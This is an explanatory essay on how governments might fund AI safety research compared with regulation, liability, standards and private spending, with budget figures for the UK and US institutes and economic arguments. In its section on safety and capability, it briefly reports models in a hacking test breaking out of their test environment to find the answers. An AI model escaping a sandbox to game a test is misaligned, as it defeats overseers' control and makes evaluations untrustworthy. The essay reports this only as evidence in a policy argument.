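# Public funding of AI safety research compared with regulation, standards and private investment

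## The policy choices and the money now spent

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, resist misuse and be open to testing. Research that makes the systems more capable has a different aim, but the two share methods, staff and computers. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), universities, non-profit groups and government institutes all do safety research, and public money pays for some of it.

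A government that wants safer AI can pay for research, require safety measures by law, make developers compensate the people they harm, write technical standards, or leave the matter to companies and donors. It can also combine several of these. Supporters of the different approaches disagree partly about facts, such as whether outside researchers can improve a model they did not build, and partly about what goes wrong when governments leave developers alone.

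The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and funds safety research. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, CAISSI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary redirected it towards national security and foreign models in June 2025. It appears in most of the budget documents as CAISI, its name from then until it was renamed in 2026.

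### What counts as safety research

The White House budget office divides research and development into three kinds, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) reproduces its definitions. Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, without a specific application in mind. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a practical purpose. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes.

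Safety research includes all three types of research and development. Finding out how a neural network stores concepts is basic research. Looking for ways to stop a model from following malicious instructions hidden in a web page is applied research, and building that defence into a product is experimental development. Running a finished test on each new model is arguably none of these, although such testing makes up much of government institutes' work.

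Budget headlines make the boundary even less clear. On October 24, 2026 the British government announced about £600m of AI-related funding, which CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, itemised. The list includes £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, £65m for countermeasures against pathogens and £130m for cyber defence. That money may well protect people from what others do with AI, but it does not pay anyone to study or change how AI models behave. Only the extra £120m for AISI clearly fits the definition used here, so counting the whole package as AI safety research would overstate funding for that research about fivefold.

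### How governments pay for research

The forms of public funding differ in who chooses the question and who bears the loss when an idea fails.

With a grant, researchers propose the work and the funder pays whether or not it succeeds. The US National Science Foundation, which works mainly through grants to universities, spent an estimated $890m on AI research of all kinds in fiscal 2025, going by the agency tables in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). (The American fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.)

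The state directly employs the researchers in a government laboratory. They can work with classified information and with models that companies will not show to the public, but the state must compete with those companies to hire them. The Institute for Progress budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee at CAISSI, including a salary of $195,200 and overheads. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

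In a contract programme, officials choose the problem first and then buy work on it, which is the reverse of a grant. The US military research agency DARPA typically works this way, and its AI research came to about $324m in fiscal 2025, according to the council's tables. The British package sets aside £60m for AI research and procurement contracts.

Prizes pay only for success, so the entrants carry the risk. They suit problems where a judge can tell whether an entrant has succeeded. The British package includes a £15m prize, but it is for AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare, and not for safety research.

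Governments can also provide computing time. The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot programme that began in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computers, data and tools. Congress gave it $30m for fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 to put the programme into law. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, feared that advanced research might otherwise happen only in private at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have made a similar offer to the British biosecurity initiative, of up to £200m in credits for using their models. Because the companies set the price of the credits, providing them may cost much less than £200m.

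### Mandates, liability, standards and levies

A mandate is a legal duty to take a safety measure, meet a safety level or submit to a test. Recent laws in a few jurisdictions impose such duties on frontier developers. Lawmakers sometimes set a level that no existing technology can reach, so that firms must invent something to comply. Economists call this technology forcing.

Liability is a firm's legal duty to compensate people it harms. The firm chooses its own precautions, and the prospect of paying compensation gives it a reason to take them.

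A standard is an agreed technical specification or test method. Firms are free to ignore it unless a law or contract refers to it. For example, a law can require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and refer to a standard for how to run the tests. A levy is a compulsory payment by an industry for a common purpose. A levy for safety research would fund the same kind of research as a public grant, but developers would pay for it instead of taxpayers.

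### Underfunded research and unpaid harm

Economists give two separate reasons why developers might do too little for safety.

Spillover is the part of a research result's value that goes to parties who did not pay for the research. A published method for detecting deception in a model helps every developer, including the rivals of whoever paid for it. In the extreme case, the result is a public good, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others and non-payers are hard to exclude. A firm that counts only its own benefit will therefore spend less on research than would be best for everyone. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, applies this argument to AI. It names interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, among the subjects that offer little short-term return to any one company.

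The other is the externality, a cost that the party causing it does not bear. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the loss. The developer therefore has too little reason to prevent such misuse, even when prevention requires no research. For example, it could delay a release for another month of testing, but it would lose a month's sales.

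Safety work can go undone for two reasons, and either can occur without the other. Research could go unfunded because each developer hopes to copy it from another, even if it would save them all money and affect nobody else. A precaution could also go unused because the people it protects are not the people who would pay for it, even if it is cheap and well known.

A hypothetical example separates the cost of inventing a safety method from the cost of applying it. Inventing the method costs $20m once, and anyone can then copy it. Applying it costs each of four developers $25m. Each developer that applies it avoids $15m of its own losses and prevents $20m of harm to outsiders.

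With no policy, applying the method would cost each developer $25m and save it $15m, a net loss of $10m. No developer applies the method, so nobody has a reason to invent it.

Suppose the law now makes developers pay for all the harm they cause. The saving from the method rises to $35m, and applying it gains each developer $10m. But a developer that spent $20m inventing it would end up $10m worse off, while the other three would each gain $10m, so each waits for another to invent it. If the four split the cost, each pays $5m and ends up $5m ahead. Patent law offers another solution if the inventor can charge the others for using the method.

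A grant without liability produces a method that developers don't use. Taxpayers spend $20m to develop it, but each developer would still lose $10m by applying it, so none does and society loses the $20m.

With both a grant and liability, all four developers apply the method. Inventing and applying it costs $120m and prevents $140m of losses, so society gains $20m net. Replacing liability with a mandate produces the same net gain but distributes it differently. Each developer loses $10m, outsiders avoid $80m of harm, and taxpayers pay for the $20m grant.

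These results depend on the numbers. If applying the method cost $12m instead of $25m, every developer would gain $3m by using it even with no liability. Their combined gain of $12m would not cover the cost of inventing it, so a grant alone would be enough. If inventing it cost only $8m, liability alone could be enough, because a single developer could pay for the invention and still gain $2m. Much of the disagreement between supporters of funding and supporters of rules is about which set of numbers AI resembles, and whether courts would make developers pay in full.

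The same example shows what economists mean by crowding. Public spending crowds in private effort when it leads private parties to spend or do more for the same purpose, and crowds it out when it leads them to spend or do less. If liability was in force and the four developers were stuck waiting for one another, the $20m grant would lead to $100m of private spending on application. If they had already agreed to pool their money, the grant would save them $20m they were about to spend. CSIS holds that public and private research are complements and that public money draws in private money, but this claim is about research and development in general. Applying it to AI safety would require separate evidence.

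### CAISSI's budget and the bills to raise it

Published figures for CAISSI's budget run from $10m to $55m. The differences come from what each figure includes.

The $55m is for NIST's AI work as a whole. It comes from the joint explanatory statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending act, in which Congress's appropriations committees direct how agencies divide their money. According to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST is to spend "no less than" $55m on AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10m is for the centre. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10m and still follow the instruction. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), writing to House appropriators with some two dozen other organisations, reads the $10m as part of the $55m. On that reading, adding the two would count the $10m twice.

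The $10m predates the current administration. Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy group, traces it to the explanatory statement for fiscal 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop reports the same $10m for each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a slightly higher base of $11m for the centre, within an AI line of $56m for fiscal 2026.

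An agency's spending in a year can also differ from its appropriation. NIST had $51m for AI in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38m, and planned to commit $70m in fiscal 2026.

The Institute for Progress arrives at $15m by adding the $10m appropriation to half of a $10m loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computing. The loan covers fiscal 2025 and 2026 together. NIST records a $4.3m transfer for computer modernisation in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund, probably as part of the loan. So $15m is a fair estimate of what CAISI could spend in fiscal 2026, but not in later years, because the loan runs out.

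For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $16m more, or $27m in all. This was the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half. Of the new money, $11m would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5m to research and published evaluations. NIST aims to publish eight test reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST's budget and policy directors (Gates and Szakal, 2026), puts the request at $28m. The most likely explanation is that the two figures use different starting points. The AI line rises by $17m from the sum Congress enacted for 2026, but by $16m once NIST has adjusted that sum for inflation.

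Congress has to decide both the maximum spending to authorise and how much cash to appropriate. H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law, would authorise $20m a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, which is less than the administration requested for fiscal 2027. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100m a year, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still marked its fiscal 2027 appropriations bill as a draft in a print dated November 12.

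The Institute for Progress estimates that a minimal centre would cost $26m a year and one able to carry out all its assigned tasks would cost $84m. It worked out the staff needed for each task and what they would cost, and added 10% for overheads, then a further 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. The estimate is therefore mostly wages, and a centre that had to run long and expensive tests on large models could need a good deal more. The institute is also arguing for a bigger budget, although the administration's $27m is close to its lower figure.

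### Other public money, and private money for scale

In July 2026, AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That implies AISI had just under $60m a year if CAISI had $10m, and just under $90m if CAISI had $15m. The £120m announced in October is additional. An Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, confirms the amount, but neither that report nor CNA's gives the number of years it covers, so it can't safely be treated as an annual increase.

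The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850m a year on CAISI if it gave the centre the same share of government spending as Britain gives AISI. That figure is a weak guide to what the centre needs, because testing a model costs about the same in any country and a larger government does not have proportionately more models to test.

American public spending on all AI research is far larger. The National Science and Technology Council's tables, excluding the Department of War and DARPA, add up to about $3.1bn for fiscal 2024 and an estimated $3.3bn for 2025. CSIS arrives at the same 2025 figure and compares it with the $16bn a national commission had recommended for that year. For 2026 the president requested about $2.2bn. Congress probably provided more, since it gave the National Science Foundation 124% more than requested, according to the Congressional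 Research Service. None of these totals lists safety separately. The council's AI category combines security, resilience and evaluation with work on perception, planning and reasoning, so $3.3bn is an upper limit on non-defence spending on safety research, and the actual amount is probably far lower.

Private safety spending is harder to measure, and there appears to be no audited total of what frontier developers spend on safety research. This is partly because the same work can count as safety research or product development, and the company decides how to label the cost. For example, a team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is also making a product that businesses will buy. Individual grants from donors are easier to trace, but there is no official total for those either.

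The table gives the sums as they stood in late October 2026, with pounds converted at CNA's rate of $1 to £0.7472.

| Money | Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, regular budget | Roughly $60m to $90m a year | July 2026 | Inferred from a ratio to CAISSI's funding | Transformer |
| AISI, additional money | £120m ($161m) | Announced October 24, 2026 | Number of years not stated | CNA |
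| CAISSI, appropriation | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | The centre alone | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISSI, with loan | About $15m | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | Institute for Progress |
| CAISSI, request | $27m | Fiscal 2027 | Proposal to Congress | NIST |
| NIST's AI work | At least $55m | Fiscal 2026 | Includes CAISSI | Federal Budget IQ |
| US non-defence AI research | About $3.3bn | Fiscal 2025, estimate | All AI research; safety not separated | National Science and Technology Council |
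| Developers' own safety research | No audited total known | 2026 | | |
| Philanthropic safety research | No official total known | 2026 | | |
| Model credits for UK biosecurity | Up to £200m ($268m) | Offered October 2026 | Gift in kind from OpenAI and Anthropic | CNA |
| Anthropic's operating expenses | Over $12bn | 2025 | All purposes | CNA |
| US private investment in AI | Over $109bn | 2024 | All purposes | CSIS |

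CAISSI's $15m is about an eighth of one per cent of Anthropic's operating spending in 2025. The investment total is two years old, and current investment is almost certainly higher. If developers put even one per cent of such sums into safety research, they would outspend both government institutes several times over, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether they do without an audited figure.

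## The case for government funding

The case for public research funding is older than AI. In 1959, the economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* that basic research often proves useful in unexpected areas. A firm that funds it may find that the results mainly help companies in other industries. The firm can't patent a fact about nature, and the benefits may take decades to arrive. It will therefore spend less on basic research than is best for society, even if its managers judge their own interests perfectly. Nelson thought large companies with many product lines would benefit more, because they have more chances to use the results.

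Kenneth Arrow extended the argument in 1962, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Research is risky, and nobody will fully insure a researcher against failure, because the insurance would remove the reason to try. Patents and secrecy help inventors limit spillovers, but when a firm hides a discovery or charges for it, fewer people use it, even though sharing it would cost almost nothing. Arrow concluded that achieving the ideal amount of research would require a funder, such as a government, that does not judge projects by profit and loss.

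Arrow's point about secrecy is especially important for safety. If a developer hides a way of detecting deception, its rivals' models may go on deceiving people, whereas hiding a cheaper training method makes rivals' products cost more. A public funder can make publication a condition of funding. Legislative text that the U.S. Congress (2025) printed in its record in July would direct the head of a federal agency to start research on interpretability and on ways to assess a model's reliability. The findings would go to other scientists unless sharing them compromised classified information or national security.

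Nelson's point about large companies weakens the case for public funding. Frontier developers are rich and sell to almost every industry, so they can use nearly anything they learn about their own models. Suppose a $10m project would create $100m of benefits and one developer expected to capture 30% of them. The developer would fund the project without a grant, and everyone else would get the other $70m of benefits. The case for public funding is strongest where the benefits are spread thinly, arrive far in the future, or go to people who aren't customers.

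### Which safety research fits the argument

Developers have good reason to fund safety work that customers notice. A company will stop paying for an AI agent that deletes its files, and a model that invents legal cases won't sell well to lawyers. Developers also have strong reasons to stop thieves from copying their models, although a stolen model could harm outsiders too.

Interpretability is closer to the kind of research Nelson had in mind. A discovery about how one neural network represents ideas may hold for other companies' networks, and it may be years before anyone can build a product on it. Large developers employ interpretability researchers, so the market provides some of this work. But Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* that current techniques explain only parts of a model's behaviour at best, and that companies lack both the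 incentive and the ability to close the gap alone.

Private firms have reason to fund some, but not all, work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave. A bank will pay for an assistant that ignores malicious instructions hidden in an email. It has less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a criminal attack someone else, and the criminal may himself be a paying customer. Firms in a network may also hold back on protection if they expect failures to reach them through less careful partners anyway. Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation, draws on studies of infrastructure protection after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and thinks AI risk will probably create the same weakest-link problem.

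Test methods have the widest range of users, since developers, customers, insurers and regulators can all use a good test, but its inventor can't easily charge them. A developer may even prefer a worse test. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, point out that companies can have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards. They see this as a structural reason why large developers may neglect research on detecting hidden abilities, although they note that Anthropic has done some.

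Competition can suppress safety spending even when a company's leaders care about safety. The economist Charles Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that each laboratory thinks slowing down alone would change nothing, and that it may be safer than its rivals. A grant pays for work by people who have no product to release, though it doesn't remove the competitive pressure on companies.

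### Independence and training

If a developer reports that its new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and only people it pays can check, outsiders have to trust a company that profits from the answer. Publicly funded researchers can develop their own tests and publish results that embarrass the developer, but they need access to the models, which companies control.

Government funding also makes researchers dependent on their funder. A state that buys AI for its army or police may not welcome research that exposes faults in those systems, and it could use research on monitoring AI agents to monitor people. Some respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues wanted more money for agent monitoring but preferred arrangements outside direct government control. Grants to universities give researchers more independence than work in a government laboratory does, especially if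 scientists choose the projects.

University grants that support doctoral students also add to the number of researchers, whereas a company that hires an experienced researcher may leave a vacancy at a university or a rival company. Many of these students will later join AI developers for higher pay. Supporters can reasonably count that as a benefit, since the graduates bring safety expertise to the companies whose models need it, but it also means that taxpayers cover part of the developers' training costs. Because training takes years, O'Brien and colleagues suggest short-term scholarships and easier routes for foreign specialists alongside longer programmes for American students.

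### When regulation is blocked

Many supporters of funding would also accept regulation but doubt that Congress will pass it. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report that the federal government is perceived as unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk in the next five to ten years. They suggest that decision-makers focus on promising measures that don't need federal action, and identify disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers as possible near-term improvements.

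Paying for research requires less agreement than writing rules, because legislators don't have to decide how safe a model must be or which companies a law should cover. They can also support research for different reasons, such as military reliability or consumer protection. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. They also want to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. Research grants fit those criteria better than a licensing agency would.

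However, developers may find it easier to ignore research that is easier to fund. In the earlier example of four developers, a grant worked on its own only when the method was cheap to apply. Funding can also prepare for regulation, because a legislature that acts after an accident will write a better law if researchers already know how to test for the fault.

### How much spending could be worthwhile

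Nobody can reliably predict how much risk a research programme will remove. A break-even analysis instead calculates how much risk the programme would have to remove to justify its cost. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), RAND researchers used this method in 2026 to examine whether a major national investment in research on AI trustworthiness could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

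In the simplest version of the method, let C be the programme's cost, p the probability of a disaster without it, and L the loss if the disaster happens. The expected loss is p × L. If the programme removes a share r of that loss, it breaks even when r × p × L = C, or r = C / (p × L).

The figures in this example are invented, not RAND's. If a research programme costs $10bn and there is a 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss is $100bn, and the research has to reduce it by 10% to break even. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is $10bn and the research would have to remove all of it. If the chance is 10% but the loss is $10 trillion, a 1% reduction is enough. The answer depends largely on the assumed probability and size of the disaster, which are the numbers experts disagree on most.

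Safer AI may also be more useful. For example, a hospital might buy a system it would otherwise have avoided. If the research brought $4bn of such benefits, the programme would need to recover only $6bn through lower risk. In the case of a 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss, the required reduction in risk would fall from 10% to 6%.

This simple formula doesn't account for how widely developers adopt the new methods. If they apply them only to models responsible for half the risk, the methods must remove 20% of the risk in those models to reduce total risk by 10%. That reduction must also be additional to what companies would have achieved without the grant. A programme that breaks even isn't necessarily the best choice either. A mandate that removed the same risk for $3bn would be better value, but finding this out would require repeating the calculation for the mandate.

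*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Jones assumes that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person in the United States, to avoid a 1% risk of death. This corresponds to $10m per life saved. If AI posed that risk over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP each year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, even when it places no value on future generations.

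One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300bn a year, about 90 times federal non-defence spending on all AI research. Jones's calculation concerns spending to reduce the risk in general. It does not show that the government should pay, that research is the best use of the money, or that anyone could spend $300bn well while trained researchers are scarce. Jones is now on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, which sells AI models and funds safety research, though Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* notes that his papers on the subject predate the move.

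### What researchers would do with $10m

Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists which research would do the most good. They invited 515 people, many of whom had written leading papers in the areas covered, and 53 responded. About half of those who gave their background worked or studied at universities. Most of the others were in industry or non-profit groups, and only one gave a government body as their main affiliation.

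The survey divided AI reliability and security into 105 research areas. Respondents picked the fields they knew and rated areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, they judged whether solving an area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10bn of economic impact. For tractability, they judged whether an extra $10m over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

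O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance and tractability ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either scale. The table shows the six highest scores, two other areas from the top 15, and one area that respondents considered important but hard to improve with $10m.

| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
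|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
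| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| Controlling access to models and hardening interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The exact order means little because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who rated the importance of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests had given a 4 instead of a 5, that area would have fallen from second place to fifth. The results for agent monitoring, hidden abilities and evaluation methods are more reliable because between 9 and 16 people rated each. Two areas in the published top 15 average below 4 for tractability, although O'Brien and colleagues describe 4 as the minimum on both scales.

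Nearly all the respondents were optimistic, with 52 of the 53 rating at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. However, they were judging fields they knew and in many cases had helped to create, and researchers have an obvious reason to believe that their own field could use another $10m. Their answers are also forecasts, which nobody tested by giving the areas $10m.

The rankings also fit Nelson's argument only partly. Economists expect firms to underinvest most in basic research, yet respondents favoured practical tests and monitoring and put traditional machine-learning theory near the bottom. Understanding how language models reason received the maximum score for importance but only 3.5 for tractability. Two years and $10m may be too little for basic research, which would strengthen the case for a government able to fund it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues make the same argument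 about eight areas they class as important but not tractable at this scale. Most of these involve security engineering, including protection against theft and tampering. Developers have their own reasons to pay for much of that, so the high cost alone doesn't show that taxpayers should pay for it.

### The American proposals

In June 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, submitted advice for the government's AI research plan. It estimated that American firms had invested almost twelve times as much as Chinese firms in 2024, and called private capital essential but insufficient. It recommended targeted federal money for research that commercial incentives leave underfunded.

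*Trust Issues*, an older analysis of National Science Foundation (NSF) grants by the Federation of American Scientists, which advises on science policy, found that robustness received about 6% of funding a year, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. If those shares still applied to the NSF's estimated $890m of AI research in fiscal 2025, robustness would get about $53m and interpretability about $18m. The federation wants dedicated programmes for such subjects. It also wants the NSF to consider trustworthiness in every AI grant application and give priority to the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Changing how reviewers judge applications could redirect money to this work without a bigger budget.

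Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to create and fund programmes for AI assurance, the work of finding and managing the risks of AI systems and making them reliable. It wants these programmes to include ambitious, long-range projects, and cites the Human Genome Project and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as precedents. It writes that NIH research funding increased biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. Patents are a limited guide to safety research, though, because a biotechnology firm can sell a patented drug, while an AI developer may earn nothing from a method that protects people who are not its customers.

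The group describes a pending bill, S. 3336, the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), as a first step. Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced it in December 2025. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to start at least two prize competitions within 270 days of enactment, one for interpretability and one for models that resist attack in at least one high-risk use in government or industry.

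Judges of the interpretability competition would consider whether an entry advances broadly applicable principles, is useful where mistakes have serious consequences, and is likely to create standards. The robustness competition could include a phase in which testers attack the entries, so its judges could measure how well each one holds up. Judging interpretability would be harder because an explanation of a model's decision can be persuasive but wrong.

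The bill would authorise $10m for fiscal 2026 to 2030, an average of $2m a year for the two competitions and their administration. The survey's tractability question also uses $10m, but the bill would spread it over five years and two fields. Prizes are paid after the work is done, so entrants would need other funding for staff and computing, which favours companies over university groups. Grants could cover those costs, and prizes could then reward the best group.

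In September 2026, PolicySoup's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* still listed the bill as in committee. This weakens the argument that public funding is politically feasible, because even a small bill with a sponsor from each party had not advanced in nine months.

### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Some critics fear that governments would pay for safety research and get more powerful AI instead. A well-known precedent is a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017 for training AI systems from people's judgements of which behaviour they preferred. The researchers hoped it would help with goals that are hard to write down. Developers later used the same basic technique to turn language models into popular chatbots.

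In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues combined models' results on general ability tests into a single capability score and compared it with the same models' results on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores closely tracked capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore make a more capable model and present the higher score as progress in safety. However, more capable models did worse on a measure of dangerous knowledge, because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

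The models in that study are now old, and a correlation between scores doesn't prove that safety research made them more capable. The concern remains, however. Predicting new abilities as models grow had the highest promise score in the 2025 survey, but one respondent warned that the resulting advances in capability could cancel out its safety benefits. Americans for Responsible Innovation presents wider use of AI in high-risk settings as a benefit of assurance research, but someone who thinks developers are already moving too fast may see it as a drawback.

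A funder can measure the safety gain at a fixed level of capability. It might compare two versions of the same model, one with the new method and one without, and check whether general ability changed too. It could also give priority to work that does little to improve products, such as tests for deception, because developers have the least reason to fund it. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, developers will produce it while competing for customers, and public money is better spent elsewhere.

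Models don't become safer in every respect as they become more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. But safety is harder to separate from capability in a research programme than in a benchmark. Published research on how models reason could help one group detect deception and another build a better model, and the funder can't control who uses it. Supporters of public funding have to argue that the safety gain justifies also helping capability research, or accept restrictions on some results and lose part of the benefit of open research.

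### Whether governments choose well

Unlike a company, which risks its own money, a government that backs the wrong project loses taxpayers' money, and officials may never find out that they chose badly. The Federation of American Scientists held a workshop in February 2026 on measuring the returns to federal research. The resulting paper, *Research Agenda*, acknowledges that current methods can only partly establish what would have happened without the funding or put a value on non-financial benefits.

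A proposal from the New Lines Institute (2026), another think tank, illustrates the danger of choosing a technique too early. It recommends spending $1.5bn over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. The institute argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning aren't becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. That may be right, but $300m a year is about 20 times what NIST's model-testing centre could spend in fiscal 2026, and much of the research may not help with frontier models if developers keep building them in other ways.

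Funders can reduce this risk by supporting competing approaches and stopping the ones that fail. They can also specify a result and let researchers choose the method, as S. 3336 would do for robustness. Expert reviewers help where experts agree, and in the 2025 survey experts agreed most on evaluation, monitoring and detection, and least on how to build safety mechanisms. A cautious government might therefore begin with test methods and spread the rest of its money across several approaches.

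Political interference is harder to prevent. The administration changed the priorities of NIST's model-testing centre in 2025 without shutting it down, and a later one could change them again. Multi-year grants to many universities are harder to redirect than a single government centre, although Congress can still cut the next year's money. Companies and donors also have biases, and public funding at least adds a funder with different biases.

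Poor judgement by officials is a problem for some of the alternatives too. To write a mandate, a government must decide which precautions work or what level of safety to require, and every developer must comply even if the government chooses badly. A bad grant wastes money but forces nobody to use the result. Liability depends less on officials' technical judgement, because developers choose the precautions and courts decide afterwards who pays for the harm.

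## The case for mandates and liability

Supporters of mandates and liability focus on the externality, the harm to outsiders that a developer doesn't pay for. They want those who create a risk to bear its cost, because they think this is fair and because they expect it to make developers use safety methods that they could ignore if the government only funded research.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should be the main means of governing AI. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives. They worry that strict liability could hold back innovation, and they note that AI may benefit people who don't pay for it. Weil answers that governments can reward those benefits directly with grants,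 tax credits or prizes. Excusing developers from paying for harm also subsidizes them, and the subsidy is largest for the riskiest products.

### Known precautions and new ones

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2008) compares two basic rules that courts can apply in *Liability for Accidents*. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

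A well-known test for negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Weil, in *Efficiency Fairness and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, gives it as B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of injury and L the size of the injury. If a $3m safety test would remove a 1% chance of a $500m loss, it would prevent $5m of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

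Both rules therefore give developers a reason to use existing precautions, provided courts judge those precautions accurately, but they differ in how they reward research into new ones. Suppose a developer takes every known precaution and its model still causes $50m of harm a year. Under negligence the developer would owe nothing, so it would save nothing by finding a way to halve the harm. Under strict liability it would save $25m a year. Shavell lists research and development among the activities that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care.

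The difference between negligence and strict liability explains an apparent disagreement about whether liability leads to new safety methods. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues that frontier developers should need official approval, says that it does not, because courts are unlikely to penalise a firm that follows normal industry practice. Weil agrees that this is true of negligence, and favours strict liability for that reason.

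Strict liability still doesn't stop rivals from copying a safety invention, so each developer may wait for another to pay for it, as in the earlier example of four developers. Weil accepts that safety research has this public-good problem and supports prizes, subsidies and government research alongside liability.

### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for a government deciding when to rely on lawsuits and when to set rules in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

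The case for liability is stronger if the company understands the risk better than officials do. Frontier developers know how they trained their models and can run far more experiments on them than a regulator can. But they don't know how to make very capable models reliably safe, and they may not know what a government's weapons experts know about the dangers of a particular biological technique. Weil adds that a court judges a system after it has failed, when the failure has revealed something about the risk, whereas a regulator has to decide beforehand. This helps the court set damages but does little for the people the failure has already harmed.

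For catastrophic risks, companies' limited ability to pay favors regulation over liability. A large developer could compensate a business whose files its agent deleted, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Regulation avoids this problem because officials can require precautions before any harm occurs.

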